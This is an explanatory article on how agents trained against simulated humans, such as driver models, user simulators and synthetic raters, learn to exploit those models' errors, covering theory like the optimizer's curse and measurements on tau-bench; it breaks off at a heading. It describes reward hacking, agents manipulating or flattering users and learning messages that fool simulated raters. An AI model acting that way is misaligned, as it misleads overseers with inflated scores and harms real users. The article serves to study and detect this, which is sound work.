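# How agents trained against simulated humans learn to exploit the flaws of the human model

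## What human models are and what it means to exploit one

A human model is a program that stands in for a person while another program, the agent, learns to deal with people. Developers of driving software, chat assistants and recommender systems train agents against human models because practice on real people is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A known weakness of this method is that an agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes and then do worse with real people.

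A self-driving car might practise merging in a simulator where every other driver brakes for whatever appears in front. The car gains points for reaching its exit and loses them for collisions. At first it waits for a gap. Occasionally, by chance, it pushes in where there is no gap, and the simulated driver behind brakes hard enough to avoid a collision. Pushing in saves time and brings no penalty, so training makes it more frequent. On a real motorway, the driver behind may be distracted and fail to brake. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem in *Waymax*, a driving simulator from Waymo. A car trained among braking traffic then hit cars that did not brake, and they suggest that it had little incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself.

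### Training against a stand-in

The car in this example learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step, the agent observes its situation and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The environment then moves to a new situation, and a reward function returns a number. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high total reward more likely. The agent sees no examples of good merges, so it learns whatever behavior scores well.

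A human model can occupy either of two places in this loop. It can be part of the environment, deciding what happens next, which is how Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe a simulated user. Or it can supply the reward, by scoring what the agent did. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, write down the objective for the first case, and in simplified notation it is

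$$J(\pi; h) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is the course of events when policy $\pi$ meets the frozen human model $h$, and $R$ is the reward for it. The policy with the highest $J$ for one given $h$ is the best response to $h$. No term in the formula refers to real people. They matter only as far as $h$ resembles them.

Developers accept this because reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and the early ones are bad. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, call learning from scratch with real users impractical for this reason. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, note that attempts outside a simulator can cost money, take days or months, annoy customers and, in medicine, lead to deaths. Human conversations are also hard to reproduce, as Phan and colleagues note, whereas a program can replay the same situation a million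 times. Unlike imitation of past behaviour, a simulator lets the agent try things that appear in no recording.

### Simulated drivers

A driver model is a human model that controls the other vehicles in a traffic simulation. The commonest in this literature is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets one thing, a car's acceleration, from the car's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give the usual form, which reads, once multiplied out:

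$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a \;-\; a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} \;-\; a\,(s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first term is full acceleration, the rate $a$ at which a car at rest on an empty road gains speed. The second term reduces this acceleration as the car approaches its desired speed $v_0$ and cancels it completely at $v_0$. The exponent $\delta$, normally 4, controls how late the car eases off. The third term is the braking. It is proportional to the square of the ratio of the desired gap $s^*$ to the actual gap, so halving the actual gap quadruples the braking.

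The desired gap has three parts. $s_0$ is the distance between bumpers at a standstill, and $vT$ is the distance the car covers in its preferred time gap $T$. The last part, in which $b$ is a comfortable rate of braking, grows when the car is closing in on its leader and turns negative when the leader pulls away. For a normal driver, Kesting and colleagues suggest a desired speed of 120 km/h, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a standstill distance of 2 metres, and values of 1.4 m/s² for $a$ and 2.0 m/s² for $b$. For an aggressive driver, they shorten the time gap to 1 second and the standstill distance to 1 metre.

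An IDM car with the normal driver's parameters is travelling at 72 km/h when another car at the same speed cuts in 16 metres ahead. The desired gap is 32 metres, twice the real one, so the IDM car brakes at about 4.4 m/s², more than double the comfortable rate. If the other car leaves only 8 metres, the formula gives about 21 m/s², which is over twice the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The equation does not cap braking, though some simulators may. It also includes no reaction time and no chance that the driver fails to notice the other car. Kesting and colleagues say that such models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. That assumption was reasonable for the original purpose, since a model of traffic jams does not need accidents, but it is less reasonable when the model is used to train an agent.

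"Always brakes" is a simplification. The IDM responds to the vehicle directly ahead and controls speed only, so it can also fail to brake when it should. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a planning benchmark, describes a junction where an IDM car forces its right of way as if the car under test were not there.

Other simulated traffic uses log replay, in which every vehicle repeats a trajectory recorded from a human driver. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, point out that this recreates the recorded scene almost perfectly until the trained car does something the original driver did not. The other vehicles still move as they did around the original driver, so they may drive straight through the trained car.

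Behavioural cloning uses the same recordings to train a policy to predict what a human driver would do in a given situation, so the policy can react as the situation changes. One example is SMART, a traffic model included in the benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026). SMART divides motion into half-second pieces and predicts the next piece for every vehicle, much as a language model predicts the next word. The persistent problem with cloning is that small errors add up, because a slightly wrong move leads to a situation that is rarer in the recordings, where the next prediction is worse.

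Some developers train agents without human data. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so one policy drives every car in the scene. This setup has no separate human model, and any likeness to human driving has to come from the reward. A frozen self-play policy can later serve as a driver model for a different agent.

### Simulated users, shoppers and listeners

A user simulator plays the user of an assistant, service agent or recommender. Older simulators follow a script. Li and colleagues built one for booking cinema tickets. At the start of each dialogue, the program draws a goal that includes what the customer knows (the film, the date, the number of people) and what the customer wants to find out. It keeps its pending moves in a stack called the "agenda". *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the stack as initially holding statements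 of the customer's constraints and requests for information, with a goodbye at the bottom. The program takes moves off the top to produce a turn and adds new ones in response to the agent. The book rejects the common label "rule-based" because the framework is probabilistic. In the cinema version, the dialogue succeeds if the agent answers every question and books the right tickets before the turn limit.

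Language models have made scripts less common, and *MUSE* (2026) sorts the newer simulators into those that developers only prompt and those that they also fine-tune. A prompted, or role-playing, simulator is a general language model told to act as a user. Suh and colleagues tell theirs what the user wants and ask it not to be too detailed; one variant adds a random persona, such as an impatient user. Prompting requires no human data, which explains much of its popularity. But the underlying model was trained to be a helpful assistant, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that it therefore plays a cooperative, well-organised user.

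Their alternative is a simulator fine-tuned on messages from real users. They took about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT and trained the model to predict the user's next message instead of the usual target, the assistant's. Each conversation comes with a short summary of the user's aim, which lets researchers steer the simulator towards a task later. The model learns when users leave from a special marker after the last assistant turn. Phan and colleagues add users' own reports of why they wrote each message, then train the simulator to show thirteen observed habits, including moving the goalposts and refusing to clarify.

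Shops and streaming services build user simulators from logs of clicks and other behaviour rather than from text. For Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, Shi and colleagues trained one network to generate customers with search requests and another to generate their reactions to a page of results: buy, turn the page or leave. A third network classifies behaviour as real or simulated, and the simulator is trained to produce behaviour that this network classifies as real. *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler design at Spotify. A classifier predicts whether a listener will finish a track, skip it, or play it past a set number of seconds. Its training data come from sessions with randomly shuffled songs, so they include reactions to sequences that an existing recommender would not choose.

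### Synthetic raters

A synthetic rater scores an agent's output in place of a person. It can be a reward model, which is a network that learns from people's ratings or choices to predict which output they would prefer, or a language-model judge, which grades against written criteria. Suh and colleagues average the scores of two judges, each of which rates a whole conversation from 0 to 10. The judges are shown what the simulated user wanted, which the assistant has to find out for itself.

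Their assistants interact with one human model and are rated by another, and either model can be wrong. *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) treats these as separate problems, one of environment design and one of reward, but they can't always be separated. For an agent that builds playlists, the prediction that a listener will skip a song is both the next event in the simulation and the agent's score.

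Developers who train against a synthetic rater often add a KL penalty, which grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the agent before reinforcement learning. The agent then maximises $R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $R$ is the reward from the rater and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages all departures from the reference policy, good or bad, including the odd outputs that a rater is most likely to misjudge.

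### Exploitation and its neighbours

Exploitation means gaining reward from a human model's errors, so that the gain disappears or reverses with real people. A simulated customer who never makes a typing mistake is unrealistic, but the agent gains no reward from that error alone, so this is not exploitation. Lin and Tomlin point out that if some peculiar message would make a simulated user cooperate when no human would, an agent will find that message with enough reinforcement learning. The agent does not have to intend to cheat. Engineers often call the result overfitting, a word that also covers other failures.

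An agent can also fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations it meets in training and in use. If no simulated driver ever flashed its headlights to let the merging car in, the car may freeze when a real driver does so. This is a lack of practice rather than exploitation. Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing simulators cause distribution shift in conversation, because their predictable replies confine the assistant to a small part of what people might say. Distribution shift and exploitation can overlap. Lin and Tomlin describe a tutor whose simulated student understands every explanation at once. The tutor never meets real confusion, which is distribution shift, and it also collects reward for explanations that would baffle a human student, which is exploitation.

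A badly specified reward is a fault in the goal, and it would remain if every simulated person were replaced by a real one. In their experiments, Fu and colleagues penalised only collisions and leaving the road, so a car could avoid both penalties while throwing its passengers against their seat belts. With a synthetic rater, it is harder to tell a badly specified reward from an exploited human model, because the rater's score is the reward. The agent has exploited the rater if the people it imitates would have scored the same output lower. If they would have scored it just as high and the output is still bad, the fault lies in taking their scores as the goal.

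An agent can also learn manipulation that would work on real people. The merging car might learn to creep forward until human drivers give way to avoid a collision. A chat assistant might learn to flatter its users. In these cases the human model is accurate and the agent also scores highly with real people, but its behavior is objectionable. A test with real people that measures only the score will therefore miss the problem. When an agent manipulates simulated users, the simulation alone cannot show whether real people share the weakness it exploits.

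### How exploitation shows

Exploitation raises the training score, so developers can't detect it from that score alone. Li and colleagues warned in 2016 that agents could learn the "errors or loopholes" of a learned simulator and that their measured quality would be misleadingly high. To detect exploitation, developers need a second score, either from real people or from a held-out human model, which they use only for testing.

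Researchers detect exploitation by saving copies of the policy during training and scoring each copy twice, once with the human model used in training and once with a held-out model or real people. Both scores tend to rise early on, because the agent first learns behavior that works with anyone, such as avoiding collisions or answering the question. If the agent then starts to exploit the training model's errors, its score with that model keeps rising while the other score falls.

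A single comparison at the end of training gives less. The transfer gap is the agent's score with its training human model minus its score with a held-out model or real people:

$$J(\pi; h_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi; h_{\text{test}})$$

A positive gap may only mean that the second partner is harder. Suppose an assistant scores 80 with a patient simulator and 60 with a brusque one. If it scored 50 and 30 before training, the gap was already 20, and training improved the assistant equally with both. Distribution shift can also widen a gap without any exploitation. The test partner may be flawed too. Replayed traffic cannot react to a car, so any departure from the recording can lower the car's score, even if the departure is sensible. A small gap doesn't rule out exploitation either, because two simulators built on similar language models may share the error that the agent has found.

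The rising-then-falling pattern is better evidence of exploitation, though long training in a narrow set of situations could also cause the fall by eroding skills the agent needs elsewhere. The evidence is strong when researchers can identify the behaviour that earns the reward and show that people respond to it differently from the human model.

Theory can explain why optimisation would lead an agent to a model's errors, and under what assumptions. Measurements of simulators against real people can show that the errors exist and how large they are, but not whether any agent exploits them. Swap tests change the simulated person after training to test whether an agent's skill depends on one particular model. Experiments with a known true rater, where researchers choose the "real" preferences themselves, can track both the model's score and the true score throughout training, but those preferences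 are artificial. Studies with human participants test whether real people are worse off, or no better off, with the trained agent. Field tests do the same with ordinary customers and traffic, where much else varies too. Experiments with remedies change the human models, or keep the agent closer to human data, and test whether the loss with unfamiliar partners or real people then shrinks.

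## Theory: why training seeks out a human model's errors

Training raises an agent's score with its human model, and that score mixes two quantities. Write $h_{\text{train}}$ for the human model and $h_{\text{real}}$ for the real person. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi; h_{\text{train}}) = J(\pi; h_{\text{real}}) + \big[\,J(\pi; h_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi; h_{\text{real}})\,\big].$$

An agent's score with the human model is the sum of its score with real people and the transfer gap, which is the difference between the two scores. The training algorithm receives only the sum, so it reinforces a change that widens the gap as readily as one that improves the score with real people. The best response to the model therefore may not do well with any real person.

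Suppose that merging earns a car +1 if the other driver yields and −10 if not, while waiting earns 0. The simulated driver yields 95% of the time, so merging is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45 in training, and the car learns to merge. Real drivers on this road yield only 70% of the time, so merging there is worth 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 10 = −2.3, and the car would do better to always wait.

An error in the human model harms the agent only if it changes what the agent does. Merging, for example, breaks even when the other driver yields 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. If real drivers yield 95% of the time, a model that yields 99% of the time is too generous, but a car trained on it still makes the right choice by merging, because 95% is above the break-even rate.

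Real policies have millions or billions of adjustable numbers rather than two options, which makes a harmless outcome less likely. At the peak of the training score, no small adjustment raises the sum of the real score and the gap, so any that improves the real score must shrink the gap by at least as much. Unless the gap is flat at that point, the agent could do better with people by giving up a little of its training score.

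### Choosing the best-looking policy

The simulated driver in the example is wrong in one direction. A human model whose errors balance out, overrating some policies and underrating others, can still mislead training. Training selects a policy that scored well, and a policy can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. With 100 options, the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 5.015 (*Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, 2026), and by symmetry the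 highest averages half of that, about 2.5. A developer who tested 100 worthless policies and took the highest estimate at face value would therefore expect that policy to be worth about 2.5.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, if the estimates are unbiased, the average disappointment (the chosen option's estimate minus its true value) cannot be negative. The analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose overestimate is zero on average.

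In the example with 100 policies, every choice was worth 0, so nobody is worse off when the predicted gain fails to appear. Harm occurs only when policies differ in worth and the model scores some more reliably than others. Suppose a cautious policy is truly worth 1 and the model scores it exactly right, while 100 risky policies are each worth −1 and receive scores with unit noise. About 90% of the time, at least one risky policy outscores the cautious one. Human models can easily have such uneven reliability, because the data behind them contain a lot of ordinary behaviour and very little of the odd manoeuvres that an agent might try.

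The curse weakens when the options are far apart. In Smith and Winkler's simulation, the disappointment falls to 0.54 when three options have true values of −1, 0 and +1. They first reported 0.22 because of a bug, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. With true values of −3, 0 and +3, the disappointment is only 0.07. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If two equally good options have independent estimates, each as likely to be high as low, the analyst has a 75% chance of overrating the winner, because only one estimate needs to be high. If the estimates always err together, the chance is 50%, and the winner's estimate is right on average.

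Policies scored with the same human model share errors. A simulated driver who brakes for everything inflates the scores of every way of cutting in by a similar amount, so the car may still learn which way of cutting in is best, but cutting in will look better than it should compared with waiting. Because errors are shared, searching through a million policies is not equivalent to making a million independent draws, and the figure of 2.5 is not a forecast for a real training run.

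Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to robots. They train a policy on $n$ simulators with randomly drawn physics and call the overestimate the "simulation optimisation bias". With human models $h_1, \dots, h_n$ in place of their simulators, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi; h_i)\Big] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[J(\pi; h)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

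The policy that scores best on a sample scores at least as high on it as the policy that is best overall. The best overall policy's sample score equals its true score on average, so the highest sample score is, on average, at least as high as the best true score. In a toy example, a catapult stands on either Mars or Venus, and the policy sets the spring so that the passenger flies as low as possible. After 30 random draws of the planet, the optimum in simulation still looked about 0.9 metres lower than the best height truly attainable.

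Muratore and colleagues prove that this overestimate shrinks on average as $n$ grows. The proof assumes that the simulators come from the same distribution as the world where the policy will operate, which is a strong assumption for human models. If every driver model brakes for whatever appears in front of it, an agent trained on a thousand of them is as overconfident as an agent trained on one.

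### How one-step errors add up

Developers seldom know how far a policy's total score with a human model differs from its score with real people. They usually measure something narrower, such as how well the model predicts a person's next move. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, relates the two.

Take an episode of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error per step, meaning the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next moves. Now run one policy twice in parallel, once with the model and once with the person, from the same starting point, and match the chance events in the two runs as closely as possible. As long as the runs agree, the agent faces the same situation in both. At each step they part with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, so after $t$ steps they have parted with a probability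 of at most $t\varepsilon$. Once they have parted, anything may happen, but the rewards cannot differ by more than 1 per step. The expected difference in reward after $t$ steps is therefore at most $t\varepsilon$, and the sum over the episode is

$$\big|J(\pi; h_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi; h_{\text{real}})\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the same result with a 4 in place of the 2, because its measure of error counts misplaced probability twice.

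With an error of 1% per step, the gap in a ten-step conversation is at most 0.45 points out of 10. In a 100-step drive, it is at most 49.5 points out of 100. Ten times as many steps make the bound 110 times as large. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some researchers let an agent practise in a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

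Beyond about 200 steps, the bound exceeds the total available reward and is therefore uninformative. Lobel and Parr attribute this looseness to double counting, since the bound keeps adding the chance of divergence for runs that have already diverged. The chance that the runs still agree after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and using this correction lowers the bound for the 100-step drive from 49.5 to 36.6.

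They also construct a case that reaches the corrected bound, which shows that the bound can't be improved. Translated to simulated humans, the case has a simulated customer who never leaves and a real customer who has a 1% chance of leaving for good at every turn. Over 100 turns, an assistant that earns 1 point for each turn the customer stays scores 100 in simulation and about 63 in reality. Every policy loses the same 37 or so points, so the loss doesn't come from the agent exploiting the simulation.

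### Accuracy where the new policy goes

The derivation used $\varepsilon$ at every step, in whatever situation the policy had reached. A developer who tests a driver model on recorded traffic instead measures the model's average error over situations that human drivers reached.

A driver model might be perfect except when a car cuts in at very close range, where it is always wrong. Human drivers cut in this way in one recorded moment out of 1,000, so the model's average error on the recordings is 0.1%. An agent that discovers the weakness may cut in during one moment in five, which raises the model's average error to 20%. That is 200 times the error the developer measured, even though the measurement was correct for the recordings.

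Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call this factor the coverage constant, $\kappa$. It is the smallest number for which

$$d_{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \kappa\, d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$$

holds for every situation $s$, every action $a$ and every policy under consideration. Here $d_{\pi}$ measures how often policy $\pi$ gets into that situation and takes that action, and $d_{\text{data}}$ how often the data contain it. Any bound that starts from the error on recorded data has to include a multiplication by $\kappa$. If the policy goes somewhere that the recordings never went, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the guarantee is void. More recordings of ordinary driving would not help.

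Control engineers have long faced this problem. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) illustrates it with a helicopter. Engineers fit a model to flights near the desired path, but the controller they derive from it flies elsewhere, where the model is inaccurate. The paper's remedy is to repeatedly fly the new controller, add the data and refit the model. The equivalent for human models is to have each partly trained agent interact with real people, which is what developers built the model to avoid. A KL penalty also narrows the gap between the agent's behaviour and the data, but it does so by keeping the agent near behaviour that the data already cover instead of by collecting more data.

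A model's errors can also be large but harmless. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the room badly, but it still ranks every policy correctly if the static has no effect on the reward. Average accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how well a model ranks policies. The errors that matter are those in situations that the agent reaches and that affect its score.

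Dann and colleagues also bound the worst gap over all policies by the best score in a second learning problem, where an agent is rewarded only for reaching situations in which the model is wrong. Ordinary training rewards reaching these situations only when the model's error raises the score.

### Generous errors attract and harsh errors deter

Let $\pi_{\text{train}}$ be the best response to the human model and $\pi_{\text{real}}$ the best policy with real people. Lobel and Parr bound the loss from using the former in place of the latter:

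$$J(\pi_{\text{real}}; h_{\text{real}}) - J(\pi_{\text{train}}; h_{\text{real}}) \;\le\; \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{real}}; h_{\text{real}}) - J(\pi_{\text{real}}; h_{\text{train}})}_{\text{model underrates the best policy}} \;+\; \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{train}}; h_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi_{\text{train}}; h_{\text{real}})}_{\text{model overrates the trained policy}}$$

The inequality holds because $\pi_{\text{train}}$ scores at least as high with the model as $\pi_{\text{real}}$ does. Lobel and Parr use it to show that the loss is at most twice the largest gap. The inequality also separates two ways training can go wrong, which the merging car can illustrate.

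| Simulated driver yields | Real driver yields | The car learns to | Score in training | Score with real drivers | Best possible with real drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | merge | +0.45 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 70% | 95% | wait | 0 | 0 | +0.45 |
| 99% | 95% | merge | +0.89 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

In the top row, the model is too cooperative, so the car learns a manoeuvre that fails. In the middle row, the model is too harsh, so the car learns to wait at a junction where it could safely have merged, giving up 0.45 points each time. Its transfer gap is zero because waiting earns 0 whoever the other driver is. A developer who looks only for a drop in score between simulation and the road would miss this fault. In the bottom row, there is a transfer gap but no harm.

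Real use tends to correct errors that make the human model too generous, but not those that make it too harsh. A car that merges too boldly produces near misses, and the next version of the driver model can learn from them. A timid car never tries the merge, so it collects no evidence that drivers would have let it in. With these rewards, the car can also lose more by merging wrongly (up to 10 points) than by waiting wrongly (up to 1). But timidity may be the worse fault in a shop's recommender, where a bad suggestion wastes a moment of the customer's attention and a missed one loses a sale. Some developers deliberately err on the harsh side by training the agent for the best worst-case score over a set of human models, an approach called max-min training.

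The same human model can be too accommodating in some situations and too harsh in others. The IDM brakes hard for a car that cuts in directly ahead, but it forces its way through at the junction that *nuPlan-R* describes. An agent trained with it therefore has a reason to be pushy when cutting in and meek at the junction. Log replay is mostly too harsh, because a recorded car never makes room for the agent, even where its driver would have done so.

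### Predicting the reaction to one's own plan

Some generous errors remain however much data is recorded, because the recordings show merges that people chose to make. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded encounters at a slip road, 700 drivers on the motorway were willing to yield and 300 were not. The merging drivers could roughly tell which were willing from cues such as a glance or a slight drop in speed, and they pushed in on 570 of the willing drivers and only 30 of the unwilling ones. The other driver therefore yielded in 570 of 600 merges, or 95%. A model that learns from these recordings will predict 95%, and it makes no statistical mistake, since that is the correct rate for merges chosen by human drivers. But an agent that pushes in every time meets all 1,000 drivers, of whom 70% yield, which gives the second figure in the merging example.

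The solution is to give the model and the agent the same cues that the merging drivers had. If the recordings show the other car slowing down, the model can learn one yielding rate for cars that slow and another for cars that do not. However, the recordings usually lack some cues, such as a glance through a windscreen.

Driving software can have a version of this problem even with complete recordings. Many planners use a prediction of what other vehicles will do. If the prediction ignores the car's own plan, the predicted vehicles never make room for it, and the planner becomes overcautious. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) therefore frames prediction as the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Researchers train such a predictor on recorded traffic by giving it one vehicle's true future path and having it predict another's.

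Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that a predictor given the first vehicle's whole path estimates the wrong quantity. In the recordings, that path was partly a response to the second vehicle. If the first car was still accelerating two seconds into the recording, the other driver had probably begun to brake after one second, and the predictor can infer the braking from the acceleration. When a planner then submits a bold plan of its own, the predictor treats the plan as evidence that the other driver is giving way. The planner needs to know what would follow from forcing an action, which is called an intervention in causal inference, but the predictor estimates what follows from observing it.

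A simulation tested this with two cars heading for one crossing point, each 15 metres away. The "human" car, an IDM with random noise added, started at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. The car that would arrive sooner at its current speed had right of way, so the human car had it at the start. The robot car's plan was to accelerate at 5 m/s² up to 10 m/s regardless of right of way.

Tang and colleagues simulated two seconds of this 10,000 times and compared two predictions. For the interventional prediction, they executed the plan and recorded what the human car did. For the conditional prediction, they weighted the outcomes by the probability that the robot car would have moved as planned if an IDM had been driving it too. An IDM without right of way rarely accelerates hard towards a crossing, so nearly all the weight fell on runs where the human car happened to slow down early.

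The conditional prediction was that the human car would always yield and the two cars would never collide. When the robot car executed the plan, the human car sometimes did not yield, and when it did, it began braking much later than predicted. The predictor overestimated the robot car's influence even though it had the exact driver model, with no fitting error.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the same fault in *Trajectron++*, a predictor trained on real traffic, using the nuScenes recordings. They cut the robot car's six-second path into three parts and calculated how much each part contributed to the prediction of another vehicle's first two seconds. What the robot car does after two seconds can't affect that period, so the later parts should contribute nothing, but they accounted for nearly 40% of the improvement in average position error. When the researchers blocked the input that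 carried the later parts, that contribution fell to zero.

The faulty predictor scores better on ordinary benchmarks. By one standard measure, the likelihood of the recorded paths, it improved on a predictor with no access to the plan by 13.4%, while the repaired version improved on it by only 4.8%. A team that relied on this measure would choose the wrong predictor for planning.

Predictors of this kind remain in use. *INTERACT* (2026) adapts SMART, the step-by-step traffic model, to account for the car's own plan without retraining. A step-by-step model can avoid the leak from later to earlier moments if each prediction uses only the part of the plan the car has already carried out. An agent that trains by acting in such a simulation also avoids the leak, since the simulated drivers react to each move as it happens. Neither arrangement removes what the model learned from merges where the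 human driver had seen a glance.

### What the theory leaves open

These results don't show that the errors training finds are large in practice. The horizon bound puts an upper limit on the effect of a 1% error over 100 steps, but the actual effect may be zero. The size of the optimiser's curse can be calculated only for independent errors with a known spread, and nobody knows the spread or correlation of a human model's errors across the policies an agent might try.

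The theory also concerns best responses, which training rarely finds. Training starts from a particular policy, often one that already imitates people, and changes it in small steps. If an error yields reward only after a long series of unrewarded moves, the agent may never find it, though it might with a larger training budget or a better algorithm. A harmless result with a weak agent is therefore poor evidence about a strong agent trained on the same human model.

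Even after researchers find a specific fault, its consequences can be hard to establish. In the nuScenes test, the parts of the path that should have contributed nothing reduced the average position error by about a centimetre, and the effect varied widely from scene to scene. Tang and colleagues consider the fault a potential safety hazard, but say its consequences are difficult to measure without putting the planner on the road. Even there, they say, the fault would show only in the small share of traffic where drivers react closely to each other.

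## Measurements: how simulated people differ from real ones

Researchers measure a human model's errors by putting the model and real people in the same situations and comparing what they do. These comparisons don't involve training an agent, so they reveal flaws an agent could exploit, but not whether an agent would learn to exploit them.

### 451 customers and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison using τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and gives the agent a database, tools for changing it and company policies to follow. Normally a language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result and gives the agent a score of 1 if they match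 and 0 if they don't.

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer instead. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent and tasks. Four of these models had been fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation.

Their measure of faithfulness, the User-Sim Index, is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them compare behaviour: style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reactions of the sort that errors provoke. They rest on simple counts, such as the share of messages with a "please" or a "thanks". If the count is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

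$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares simulated and real customers' answers to a questionnaire about the service.

The index was 92.7 when the researchers compared the human groups with one another, and 76.0 for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. More capable models were not reliably more faithful. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. UserLM-8B, the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The test may disadvantage such models, because they learned to write like users and τ-bench also requires them to follow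 detailed instructions.

With real customers, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. It was lower with the four specialised simulators, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor instruction-following rather than realism. The higher rates show that most simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. They are not evidence of exploitation, because the agent had not trained against these simulators.

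*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers could either overstate or understate an agent's success with real people. The study used 18 retail tasks, three for each number of successes, from zero to five, that a GPT-4o agent had achieved in five runs with a simulated customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took the customer's place. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of American participants. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8%.

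The second gap results partly from how the tasks were selected. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail it five times in a row about one time in six, so the agent will tend to do better when retested on tasks chosen because it failed them. Across all 18 tasks, the simulated success rate was 50% by design, modestly higher than the 45.2% with American participants. The choice of simulator can make a larger difference. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

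### Ratings and rewards

A simulated customer can also rate the service, and a developer could use its ratings as the reward. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, in this role, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It was also more willing than people to use the agent again, but it judged whether the agent had completed the task slightly more harshly than people did.

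Average ratings like these do not show whether the rater is more generous to some kinds of conversation than to others, which is the error an agent could exploit.

The benchmark's reward had little relation to participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality had almost the same distribution in both groups. Participants may have been wrong in some cases, since a customer can leave satisfied even though the agent entered the order incorrectly. But the reward is also badly specified, because it doesn't measure how pleasant or efficient the service was.

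### Too cooperative

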